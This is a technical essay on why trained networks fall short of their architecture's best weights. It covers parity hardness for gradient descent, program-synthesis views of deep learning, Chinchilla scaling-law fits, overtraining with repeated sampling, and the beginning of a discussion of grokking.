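| Pruning or quantization | The original weights were not the best, if the reduced network fits the same machine | An unchanged score reveals spare capacity, which may have no use |
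| Contest with a fixed file size | The earlier program fell short on the machine that the rules define | The contestants may share the same blind spots |

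## What gradient descent can and cannot find

In Lehmann's puzzle games, training probably missed the good weights because the learners lacked information. But gradient descent can also miss good weights when the training examples contain all the information needed to find them.

In Russell and Subramanian's terms, every setting of the weights is a program, so gradient descent is a search over programs. Unlike a programmer, who can replace a whole subroutine at once, gradient descent moves only in small steps, so which programs it reaches depends heavily on the initial weights.

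### Starting weights that do the work

Gradient descent can solve a very wide range of learning problems if it starts from the right weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, consider problems in which a function is drawn at random from a known distribution and a learner has to predict its outputs from examples. They prove that if any algorithm can do this with accuracy $\alpha$ in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length), then there is a network of polynomial size, with particular starting weights, that stochastic gradient descent can train to practically the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. Each step uses one example, and the result holds even with a limited amount of noise in the gradients.

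Whoever sets the starting weights must not know which function was drawn. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because a network of size about $T^2$ can compute any yes-or-no function that takes $T$ steps to compute, and they could simply write the function into the weights.

Theorists already knew that networks of polynomial size keep approximation and estimation error low if the learner finds the weights with the lowest training loss. Finding those weights is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Abbe and Sandon's theorem shows that gradient descent can keep optimization error low too.

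The proof builds a network that emulates the given learning algorithm. The network's weights serve as the algorithm's memory, and the gradient steps write examples into that memory and process them. The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because the starting weights already contain the learning algorithm. Someone who has the algorithm could run it directly, and Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no obvious practical reason to use gradient descent instead.

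The theorem also lets the designer choose a network to suit the problem, while a judge has to assess a given one. It guarantees only that the network will match the best efficient learning algorithm, which may itself fall far short of $l_{\text{opt}}$. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that nobody can prove deep learning fails on an efficiently learnable problem without restricting something, such as the starting weights, the batch size or the precision of the gradients.

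### Parities

The standard example of a problem that defeats gradient descent is learning a *parity*. The input is a list of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the values at a hidden set $S$ of positions:

$$p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

If $S$ contains positions 1, 3 and 4, the input $(+1, -1, -1, -1, +1)$ has the label $(+1)(-1)(-1) = +1$. A learner that knows all but one of the positions in $S$ still does no better than guessing, getting half the labels wrong, because the missing value flips the label half the time.

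Other algorithms learn parities easily. Each example gives one linear equation about which positions belong to $S$, so for 50 positions about 60 examples almost always determine $S$, and Gaussian elimination solves for it. A network with one hidden layer of about $n$ units can compute any parity. A network of that size that only guesses is therefore 50 percentage points less accurate than the best network of its size, even though the examples contain enough information to find perfect weights.

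To see what gradient descent gets from the same examples, take the squared-error loss for a network with output $f$ and label $y$. Its slope with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right]$$

Only the second term depends on the labels. It measures how strongly the hidden parity correlates with $\partial f / \partial w$, which is itself a function of the input. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. Therefore, if a function stays between $-1$ and $1$, its squared correlations with all $2^n$ parities add up to at most 1 and average at most $2^{-n}$. For 50 positions, the typical correlation is at most about 3 in 100 million, and detecting a correlation that small by averaging takes about $10^{15}$ examples. Nearly all the slopes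 therefore look the same whichever set of positions defines the hidden parity.

Abbe and Sandon turn this into a general measure called *cross-predictability*. They draw two functions $F$ and $F'$ independently from the distribution, and average the square of their correlation:

$$\text{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\big(\mathbb{E}_X[F(X)F'(X)]\big)^2$$

For parities on a random set of $k$ out of $n$ positions, this is one divided by the number of such sets. With $n = 50$, it is 1/1,225 for two-position parities, 1/19,600 for three and about one in ten billion for ten. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on the full data distribution, with noise and polynomial resources, can learn these parities only if $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows.

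### Noise, batch size and symmetry

Abbe and Sandon's lower bound on the error shows how the conditions interact:

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \text{CP}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the gradients and $m$ is the batch size. $J$, the "junk flow", is the total size of the gradient steps that training would take on random labels. Suppose $J/\sigma$ is 10 and the hidden set is a random subset of 100 positions:

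| Batch size | Error is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
| 4,096 | No limit |
| 100 million | 0.40 |
| 1 trillion | 0.49 |
| Exact average over all inputs | 0.4999997 |

The noise matters because an exact average still contains a trace of the hidden parity, which a learner with unlimited precision could in principle amplify. Small batches matter because the gradient from a single example can reveal that example's label in full, and Abbe and Sandon's special network stores it. Averaging over a huge batch mixes the labels together. Stochastic gradient descent is ordinarily used to approximate full gradient descent with less computation, but it can learn parities, which noisy full gradient descent can't.

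The bound in this example is vacuous at a batch size of 4,096, which Ruoss and colleagues used for their chess networks, so it doesn't explain why ordinary training with moderate batches would fail on long parities. Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random in the same way for every input position, so the network has no initial preference for the positions that determine the parity. Because of this symmetry, a proof that training fails on a randomly chosen set of positions, whatever the starting weights, also shows that training from random weights fails on a typical fixed set of that size.

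Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent from random weights fails on long parities, but their proofs assume extra conditions, such as more noise or updates to only a few weights at each step. They conjecture that no such conditions are needed if the target is almost uncorrelated with the functions that random networks compute. The failure of ordinary training on long parities is therefore well supported but not fully proved.

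Gradient descent can learn short parities. A reader's comment on *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes research on how ordinary networks learn them. For example, a unit with five inputs and all weights equal to 1 outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the label $y$ is the product of inputs 1 and 2, the label-dependent part of the gradient step changes weight $i$ in proportion to the average of $y x_i$, counting zero whenever the unit is inactive. This average is $3/16$ for the first two weights and $-1/16$ for the other three. The first step therefore raises the weights on the two inputs that determine the label and lowers the rest.

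This signal fades quickly as the parity gets longer, and according to the same reader, networks need close to $n^k$ steps. With 50 positions, a three-position parity takes 125,000 steps and a ten-position parity takes about $10^{17}$. The reader calls this the computational limit, but it applies only to methods that work from noisy averages, since Gaussian elimination solves parities of any length.

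In one experiment, a network had to combine the answers to $k$ simple image questions into one parity. With only the final label, it stopped learning at around four questions. When it also received the intermediate answers as targets, it could handle up to 20. The target program was the same in both cases, but the intermediate targets gave gradient descent a slope to follow. Real data sometimes supplies such steps by itself, when simple features are useful on their own and also form part of more complex ones.

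### A transformer that learns to search

Proofs that gradient methods succeed on a realistic algorithm are rarer. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an agent that looks for a goal hidden at the end of one branch of a tree. At each step, the agent sees the current node and whether it is a junction, a dead end or the goal, then moves down to a child or back up. Repeating an action at the same node ends the episode, and the only reward comes from reaching the goal.

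The best-known solution is depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last node with an untried branch, and takes it. Yang and colleagues first set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it does this with two attention heads. One head tracks which branches the agent has tried at the current node, and the other detects dead ends and triggers the move back up. Yang and colleagues then proved that policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded actions more likely, finds the same mechanism without training on examples of good search.

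Much of this success comes from the training order. In a tree with two branches at every junction, an agent that picks among the three actions at random finds the goal 37 percent of the time at depth 1, 14 percent at depth 2 and less than 0.01 percent at depth 10, so an untrained agent in a deep tree would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Yang and colleagues trained their agent on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2, and proved that the resulting agent also succeeds on deeper trees.

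When some branches are more likely to hold the goal and later rewards count for less, training produces a search that tries the more likely branches first. Suppose the goal is behind the left branch 80 percent of the time in a tree of depth 1. Going left first takes 1.4 moves on average, while going right first takes 2.6. Yang and colleagues prove that the learned order has the shortest expected path of any search policy, so it has no shortfall by this measure. This is a much stronger result than most theorems about training provide.

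But the architecture contains strong hints. The analysis fixes 15 of the 16 blocks in each head's attention matrix at zero. The remaining block lets one head compare nodes and the other compare dead-end labels, the two comparisons depth-first search needs. This is much less help than Abbe and Sandon's starting weights, but in a full-size language model, training has to find such a division of labour without these hints.

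### Deep learning as a search for simple programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Zach Furman, January 2026) argues that deep learning works so well because it performs a tractable version of *Solomonoff induction*. This ideal method of prediction weights every program that could have produced the data so far by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both reproduce a sequence, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish.

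Furman's most direct evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have analyzed. One network learned to add numbers on a circular scale using trigonometric identities. Another recognizes cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Furman adds that a network that generalizes well from correctly labeled photographs can also memorize the same photographs with random labels. If training did not favor simple rules, there would be little reason to expect the network to find one when memorizing would also fit the data.

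Furman presents this as a hypothesis with two large gaps. Programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so nobody can yet say where in weight space one program ends and the next begins. Researchers also don't know why a local search would find simple programs efficiently. One speculative answer is that simple programs lie along the paths to more complex ones, so gradient descent can build the complex ones in stages.

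One commenter points out that all networks of a given architecture have the same number of weights, and so are equally long as programs, which means Furman's argument must be about simple functions rather than short programs. Furman replies that many weights may do nothing, so the *effective* program can be shorter than the weight count suggests. Two networks that compute the same function can also respond differently to further training, so the function alone does not describe the search. Another commenter, who has a doctorate from a program-synthesis lab, finds the hypothesis almost obvious but expects "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest". A further objection is that architecture affects how well networks generalize, which a universal preference for simplicity would not explain.

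Parities are a more serious problem. A parity has a very short program, and so does a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones if standard cryptography is secure. Solomonoff induction would find both from little data. Furman agrees that gradient descent would not, and concludes that an account of deep learning has to include the path training takes. This narrows the hypothesis to simple programs that gradient descent can reach, and nobody has a general rule for which ones those are.

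Even if the hypothesis were correct, it would not bound the shortfall, because $l_{\text{opt}}$ is defined by performance regardless of length. In a domain full of exceptions, the best program may be long.

### A test on number sequences

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison with Solomonoff induction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that the usual training loss rewards only a match with the probabilities in the training text and gives no extra weight to shorter programs. In their view, more computation improves the match but does not change what the loss rewards.

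They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a class of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that mixes many programs and gives this code a weight of one tenth assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the code's probability. Its total log loss can therefore exceed the code's by at most $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, however long the sequence is.

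None of the models stayed within that limit. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. On sequences of 256 digits, the three closest models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the code a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Others kept falling further behind. The models also gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class produces.

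This is good evidence that these models approximate Solomonoff induction poorly when they continue number sequences in a prompt. It is weaker evidence against Furman's hypothesis, which is about how training selects weights. Zenil and colleagues separate the two questions and allow that a language model may learn program-like procedures. Their main disagreement with Furman is over whether a preference for simple programs can come from something other than the loss. An implicit bias is such a preference, and Furman attributes it to the way weights determine functions.

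A more direct experiment would train new networks on data from many programs of known length, matched so that simple counts of digits and short patterns are equally informative. If training is a search for simple programs, networks should need fewer examples for shorter programs, whereas program length should make little difference if training is only statistical compression. Researchers would have to predict beforehand which programs gradient descent can reach, since otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss every failure as another function that, like parity, gradient descent cannot learn. It would also help to repeat the regret test of Zenil and colleagues on these networks and see whether the gap closes as the networks grow.

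### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, and one of these turned out to be false in October 2026. In the problem 3-SAT, an algorithm has to decide whether true-or-false values for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for it takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

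$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. This also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, SETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation.

There has been no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. But proofs that assume ETH or SETH no longer support their conclusions. Those conclusions may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes.

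*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) shows that, assuming a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), certain logic formulas without negation take more than polynomial time to learn. For neural networks, ETH supports claims that, as the number of inputs grows, brute force is essentially the fastest way to train a two-layer network exactly. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) supports claims that computing exact attention takes time proportional to the square of the text length.

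The main obstacles to finding good weights rest on other foundations:

| Hardness result | Assumption | Does the refutation affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent on the full distribution cannot learn long random parities | None | No |
| No fast algorithm always finds the weights with the lowest training loss | P ≠ NP | No |
| No fast algorithm learns conjunctions agnostically | RP ≠ NP | No |
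| No fast algorithm learns all networks with one hidden layer from Gaussian inputs | Lattice problems are hard | No |
| Brute force is essentially the fastest exact training for two-layer networks | ETH | Yes |

P ≠ NP is the unproven conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no fast algorithm. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises against expecting AI to settle it soon. *Why ReLU?* (2026) explains why the conjecture matters for real networks, which store each weight in a limited number of bits. If the number of layers is constant, checking whether given weights reach a given training loss is quick, so finding such weights would be easy if P equalled NP. Li and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for learning networks with one hidden layer would be a major breakthrough on lattice problems, which involve finding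 short vectors in a high-dimensional grid.

The parity result would hold even if P equaled NP. Fast algorithms for parities already exist, but gradient descent has difficulty learning them because noisy averages of the gradient carry almost no information about the hidden set.

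## Compute-optimal training as a choice under a budget

Developers stop gradient descent early, even when it is heading towards good weights. With the same computation, they could have trained a smaller network for longer or a larger one more briefly, and the usual advice is to pick the combination of size and training length that gives the lowest loss. The resulting network performs worse than it could have, because its developers chose not to train it further. Estimates of this shortfall usually come from a formula fitted to many training runs.

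### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. An earlier study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold budget on 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers had accordingly built ever larger networks and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods fits the final loss of all the runs with

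$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" interprets $E$ as the entropy of text, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The size term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with $N$ parameters. The data term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. In the three-way split of the loss, the size term is approximation error, and the data term is estimation and optimization error combined. If the architecture is the machine and the loss is the performance measure, the data term is how far the trained model falls short of the bounded-optimal one.

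A training run takes about $C = 6ND$ operations. With $C$ fixed, $D = C/(6N)$, so every added parameter costs some tokens. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to $N$ is zero:

$$-\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha+1}} + \frac{\beta B}{N D^{\beta}} = 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In other words, a network with 1 percent more parameters and 1 percent fewer tokens gains about $\alpha$ percent of the size term and loses about $\beta$ percent of the data term. At the optimum the two changes cancel. The data term then makes up a fixed share of the reducible loss, which is everything above $E$:

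$$\frac{B/D^{\beta}}{A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With the published exponents, this share is about half. A compute-optimal network is therefore not the best program for its architecture. Its builders deliberately stop training before that point because halving the data term would take 6.6 times as many tokens (with $\beta = 0.366$), and the same computation would lower the loss more if part of it went into a larger network.

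### Chinchilla's shortfall under two fits

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had the same training budget as Gopher, an earlier network with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

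There are two sets of constants for the formula. The original one, before rounding, is

$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula again and got

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For Chinchilla, the refit gives a size term of $482.01/5915 = 0.081$ and a data term of $2085.43/27{,}737 = 0.075$. The table compares these with the original constants:

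| Constants | Size term | Data term | Data term's share | Best size for Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded as printed | 0.083 | 0.163 | 66% | 32 billion |
| Original, unrounded | 0.085 | 0.142 | 63% | 41 billion |
| Refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 48% | 73 billion |

The best program for Chinchilla's architecture would give the actual next token more probability than Chinchilla does, by a geometric average of about 8 percent under the refit and 15 to 18 percent under the original constants. The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the fit, even though both fits describe the same experiments.

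The original constants also give results that differ from those of the paper's other two methods. One method finds the lowest loss for each amount of computation from the training curves of networks of fixed size. The other trains networks of different sizes with the same computation and finds the best size. For a network with 67 billion parameters, these methods give optimal training sets of 1.5 and 1.7 trillion tokens, while the fitted formula gives 4.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a slight curvature in the data, combined with a fitting method that gives little weight to outliers.

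Besiroglu and colleagues found a simpler cause. They recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. Their refit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, whereas they estimate that the original fit gives about 70. One of Chinchilla's lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before reaching the best constants, so the fit itself had an optimization error.

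Rounding made the problem worse, because printing $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 15 percent at 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave a suspiciously narrow uncertainty range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

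The choice of size affects the shortfall much more than it affects the loss. With the unrounded original constants, the recommended network of 41 billion parameters has a loss only 0.003 below Chinchilla's, but its data term is 0.122, compared with 0.142 for Chinchilla. A loss close to the lowest for a budget is therefore weak evidence that a network is close to its own best weights.

### Why the data term may understate the shortfall

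The formula can only describe trained networks. Its limit for unlimited data, $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, is only the loss that one training method approaches, as with Busbridge and colleagues' formula for directly trained networks. If better weights exist that the method never finds, the fitted size term or $E$ includes the difference in loss. The full shortfall is then the data term plus that difference.

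Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that $L(N, D)$ should ideally mean the loss of the best architecture of size $N$ under the best training method that uses $D$ tokens. In practice, researchers try one configuration for each pair $(N, D)$, usually guided by earlier tuning.

Their experiments show how much the configuration can matter. To explain why Kaplan and colleagues had recommended such large networks, they first reproduced the older result. On one of their two data sets, the best network size grew as $C^{0.84}$. Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the steps are still growing, lowered it to 0.60, because small networks had been reaching their compute-optimal point before the warm-up was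 over. Matching the decay of the step size to the length of each run made little difference, but choosing the batch size and other optimizer settings separately for each network brought the exponent to 0.50, the value Hoffmann and colleagues had found.

At small budgets, the shorter warm-up and the better optimizer settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5. That is several times Chinchilla's whole data term, and anyone fitting a formula to the untuned runs would have attributed part of it to the size of the networks. Both changes made only a marginal difference at the larger budgets Porian and colleagues tried, so the hidden part of Chinchilla's shortfall, which nobody has measured, may be much smaller than 0.5.

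The formula also assumes that the value of extra data does not depend on the size of the network. Hoffmann and colleagues justified this with theoretical results on how fast stochastic gradient descent converges. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption on two large sets of training runs and found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. They therefore raise the sum of $A/N^{\alpha}$ and $B/D^{\beta}$ to a power $k$, as Busbridge and colleagues did in their work on distillation. Setting $k = 1$ gives the original formula. Videau and colleagues found values of $k$ between 0.31 and 0.45, and their version predicted the losses of larger runs more accurately.

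The condition for the best size stays the same, because the power does not change where the sum is smallest. But the shortfall is now the difference between the loss at $D$ tokens and the loss with unlimited data, and its share of the reducible loss at the optimum is

$$1 - \left( \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta} \right)^{k}$$

With the constants for either set of runs, this comes to about a fifth instead of half. The shortfall may not be smaller in absolute terms, because these fits also have a lower $E$ and hence more reducible loss. For one set of runs, $E$ fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not take this to mean that text has almost no entropy. None of their runs are long enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible.

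Hoffmann and colleagues' data are much closer to the original formula. Videau and colleagues report $k$ between 0.77 and 0.90 for those data and a set of runs on computer code. With these values of $k$, the shortfall is 41 to 46 percent of the reducible loss if $A/N^{\alpha}$ and $B/D^{\beta}$ are equal. "About half" therefore describes Chinchilla reasonably well, but it is not a general law.

Trusting any single fit is also risky. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. For each set, they looked for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. At 300 times the largest training budget in the data, the predicted computation needed to reach the same loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread comes from the standard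 procedure stopping short of the best fit, but better fitting doesn't always remove it. On artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

Estimating the shortfall requires extrapolating to the loss with unlimited data, which is further beyond the evidence than any of these predictions. For Chinchilla, 0.075 is a reasonable central estimate of the part of the shortfall that more data would remove, but its second significant digit means little because of this extrapolation.

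### How firm is the rule of 20 tokens per parameter?

The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is more robust than the individual terms. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper do not match the architectures it lists. A standard formula gives counts up to 15.2 percent lower than the published ones. They repeated the fit with the published counts, the standard formula and an adjusted formula that reproduces most of the published counts. The best ratio was near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

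Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifts the best ratio but leaves it nearly constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count distorts the fit more, because it changes small networks proportionally more than large ones. This mistake is easy to make when researchers disagree about whether to count vocabulary parameters. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, the fitted $\alpha$ ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio rose or fell with the budget. With $\beta$ at about 0.37, the data term's share at the optimum would range from 35 to 57 percent.

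All these checks use the same training runs, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters can also change with other data. In Videau and colleagues' fits to two sets of runs, the best ratio falls with budget in one set and rises in the other.

It also depends on what the network learns to do. Instead of predicting the next token, a *diffusion language model* learns to fill in tokens that training has hidden at random, and can produce several tokens at once. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained such models with up to 11 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens and fitted

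$$L = 2.413 + \frac{798.6}{N^{0.379}} + \frac{4604.9}{D^{0.378}}$$

The exponents are almost equal, so the data term is again about half of the reducible loss at the optimum. But for the same computation, the best networks are smaller than ordinary language models and need two to five times as much data. Ni and colleagues attribute this to hiding part of each text, which leaves the network less to learn from in a single pass. The floor of 2.413 is not comparable with Chinchilla's, partly because training a diffusion model minimizes an upper bound on the usual loss.

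Their example is LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. They call LLaDA severely overtrained and recommend 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens for the same computation. By their formula, though, LLaDA's loss is only about 0.004 above the lowest possible for its budget. The data term is 41 percent of LLaDA's reducible loss, so LLaDA should be somewhat closer to its own best weights than a compute-optimal diffusion model would be to its own.

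### Three different problems

The word "optimal" refers to different things in these comparisons, depending on what the builder can change and what is scarce:

| Problem | What the builder chooses | What is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | The weights | The architecture |
| Best training run | Number of parameters and tokens | Training computation |
| Best training and use | Number of parameters, tokens and sampled answers | Computation for training and for answering |

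A network can be a good solution to one of these problems and a poor solution to another. The refit gives the following values for four networks:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.104 | 0.053 | 1.974 |
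| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.182 | 0.066 | 2.065 |

Of the four architectures, Gopher's would perform best with its best possible weights, but its trained weights fall furthest short of that. The network with 35 billion parameters reaches the same loss as Chinchilla and is closer to the best its own architecture can do. It is still a mistake if the goal is the best training run, because it takes 30 percent more computation to train than Chinchilla.

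The smaller network can still be the better choice for someone who plans to use it heavily. At two operations per parameter, it saves 70 billion operations on every token. After it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, these savings equal the extra compute used to train it. This is why developers *overtrain* small networks such as Llama-2-7B, using far more tokens than the compute-optimal number.

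Overtraining cannot reach the loss a developer wants if the size term alone exceeds it. Under the refit, no network with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla using the same training method, however much data it was trained on.

### When the network can try several times

Cheap answers have another advantage, which is that a small network can try a question many times for the price of one attempt by a large network. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* includes this in the choice of network. The builder picks the number of parameters $N$, the number of tokens $D$ and the number of attempts $k$ under two separate limits:

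$$6ND \leq C_{\text{train}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2Nk \leq C_{\text{inf}}$$

The performance measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a question that the network answers correctly with probability $p$, this is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Suppose the budget allows two attempts by a large network that is right 20 percent of the time, or 27 attempts by a weaker network that is right 5 percent of the time. The large network's pass@2 is 36 percent, and the weaker network's pass@27 is 75 percent.

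The study used 106 saved networks with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on between about 50 million and 120 billion tokens. It tested them on eight tasks, four from existing benchmarks and four newly generated. Two models of the results, one for the loss and one for pass@k itself, predict that the best networks are much smaller and trained on far more data than the usual rule recommends.

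The largest training budget was $2.56 \times 10^{19}$ operations. At that budget, the best overtrained network on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had 37 million parameters and was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The compute-optimal network had 455 million parameters and was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter. An inference budget of two billion operations per token allowed 27 attempts with the small network and two with the large one. The small network scored 49.9 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the large one.

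The overtrained networks also scored higher on the other seven tasks. But the networks labelled compute-optimal on those tasks had 611 or 901 million parameters, so the budget allowed only about 11 or 5 training tokens per parameter. Some of their disadvantage may come from too little data, even by the usual rule. Several scores were also very low. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained network scored 0.14 percent and the other 0.07 percent.

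To check the forecasts, the researchers fitted both models to 85 ordinary networks and predicted the scores of the overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8 percent for the model of the loss and 8.4 percent for the model of pass@k, and both tended to overestimate performance. The overtrained networks kept their advantage after further training on three of the tasks. For example, after one kind of fine-tuning on SciQ science questions, an overtrained network with 84 million parameters scored 66.8 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for a compute-optimal one with 347 million. The recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained networks are harder to fine-tune.

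These results depend on the performance measure. Pass@k gives full credit for one right answer among 27, which makes sense if something, such as a test suite for code, can pick out the right one. A reader who wants the missing last word of a passage has no such test. If the system has to submit a single answer, the small network loses part of its advantage, and the best size may be larger. The experiments also stop at 901 million parameters, while the forecasts extend to training budgets of $10^{25}$ operations, about 400,000 times the largest in the data.

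### Which of these is bounded optimality?

Finding the best weights for a fixed network is a bounded optimality problem in Russell and Subramanian's sense, with the architecture as the machine. Their definition doesn't include the computation needed to find those weights. Compute-optimal training stops short of the best weights to save computation, and this shortfall accounts for about half of the network's reducible loss.

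Compute-optimal training solves the builder's problem of how to use a training budget, but the resulting network may still be far from $l_{\text{opt}}$. Even if the training budget counted as part of the machine, compute-optimality would not guarantee bounded optimality, because the formula compares only model sizes and amounts of data under one training method. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss by a factor of about 30, mostly through choices that the formula leaves out.

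Choosing for training and use together combines a limit on the machine with a limit on the builder. The machine's limit is the computation allowed per answer, much like the deadline in Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter. The number of parameters and the number of attempts are features of the program that runs on the machine. The builder's limit is the training budget. If that budget were unlimited, the problem would be to find the best combination of architecture, weights and number of attempts that fits the limit on computation per answer. This would be bounded optimality with the chip as the machine, restricted to programs that sample repeatedly from one transformer. With a limited training budget, the solution is the best program that the builder can find within that budget by a particular method.

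## Why training selects memorizing or generalizing solutions

A network can learn to answer every training example correctly either by storing the answers or by following a rule that also works on new inputs. These two programs use the network's weights differently, and this affects which one gradient descent produces. Sometimes a longer training run replaces one with the other.

### Grokking

In addition modulo 113, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The full addition table has 113² = 12,769 entries, one for each pair of numbers. Power and colleagues reported in 2021 that a small network trained on part of a table like this soon gets the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. After much more training on the same data, it starts to get the others right too. They called this *grokking*.

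*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows a training run in which a one-layer transformer answered every training example correctly by step 200. Its test loss started to fall only at about step 3,500, and it generalized well by step 6,000.

Suppose the training set contains 30 percent of the pairs of numbers and every pair is equally likely in use. A program that only stores the training answers scores about 0.3, so its shortfall is about 0.7. A program that adds correctly has no shortfall. Both programs have 100 percent training accuracy.

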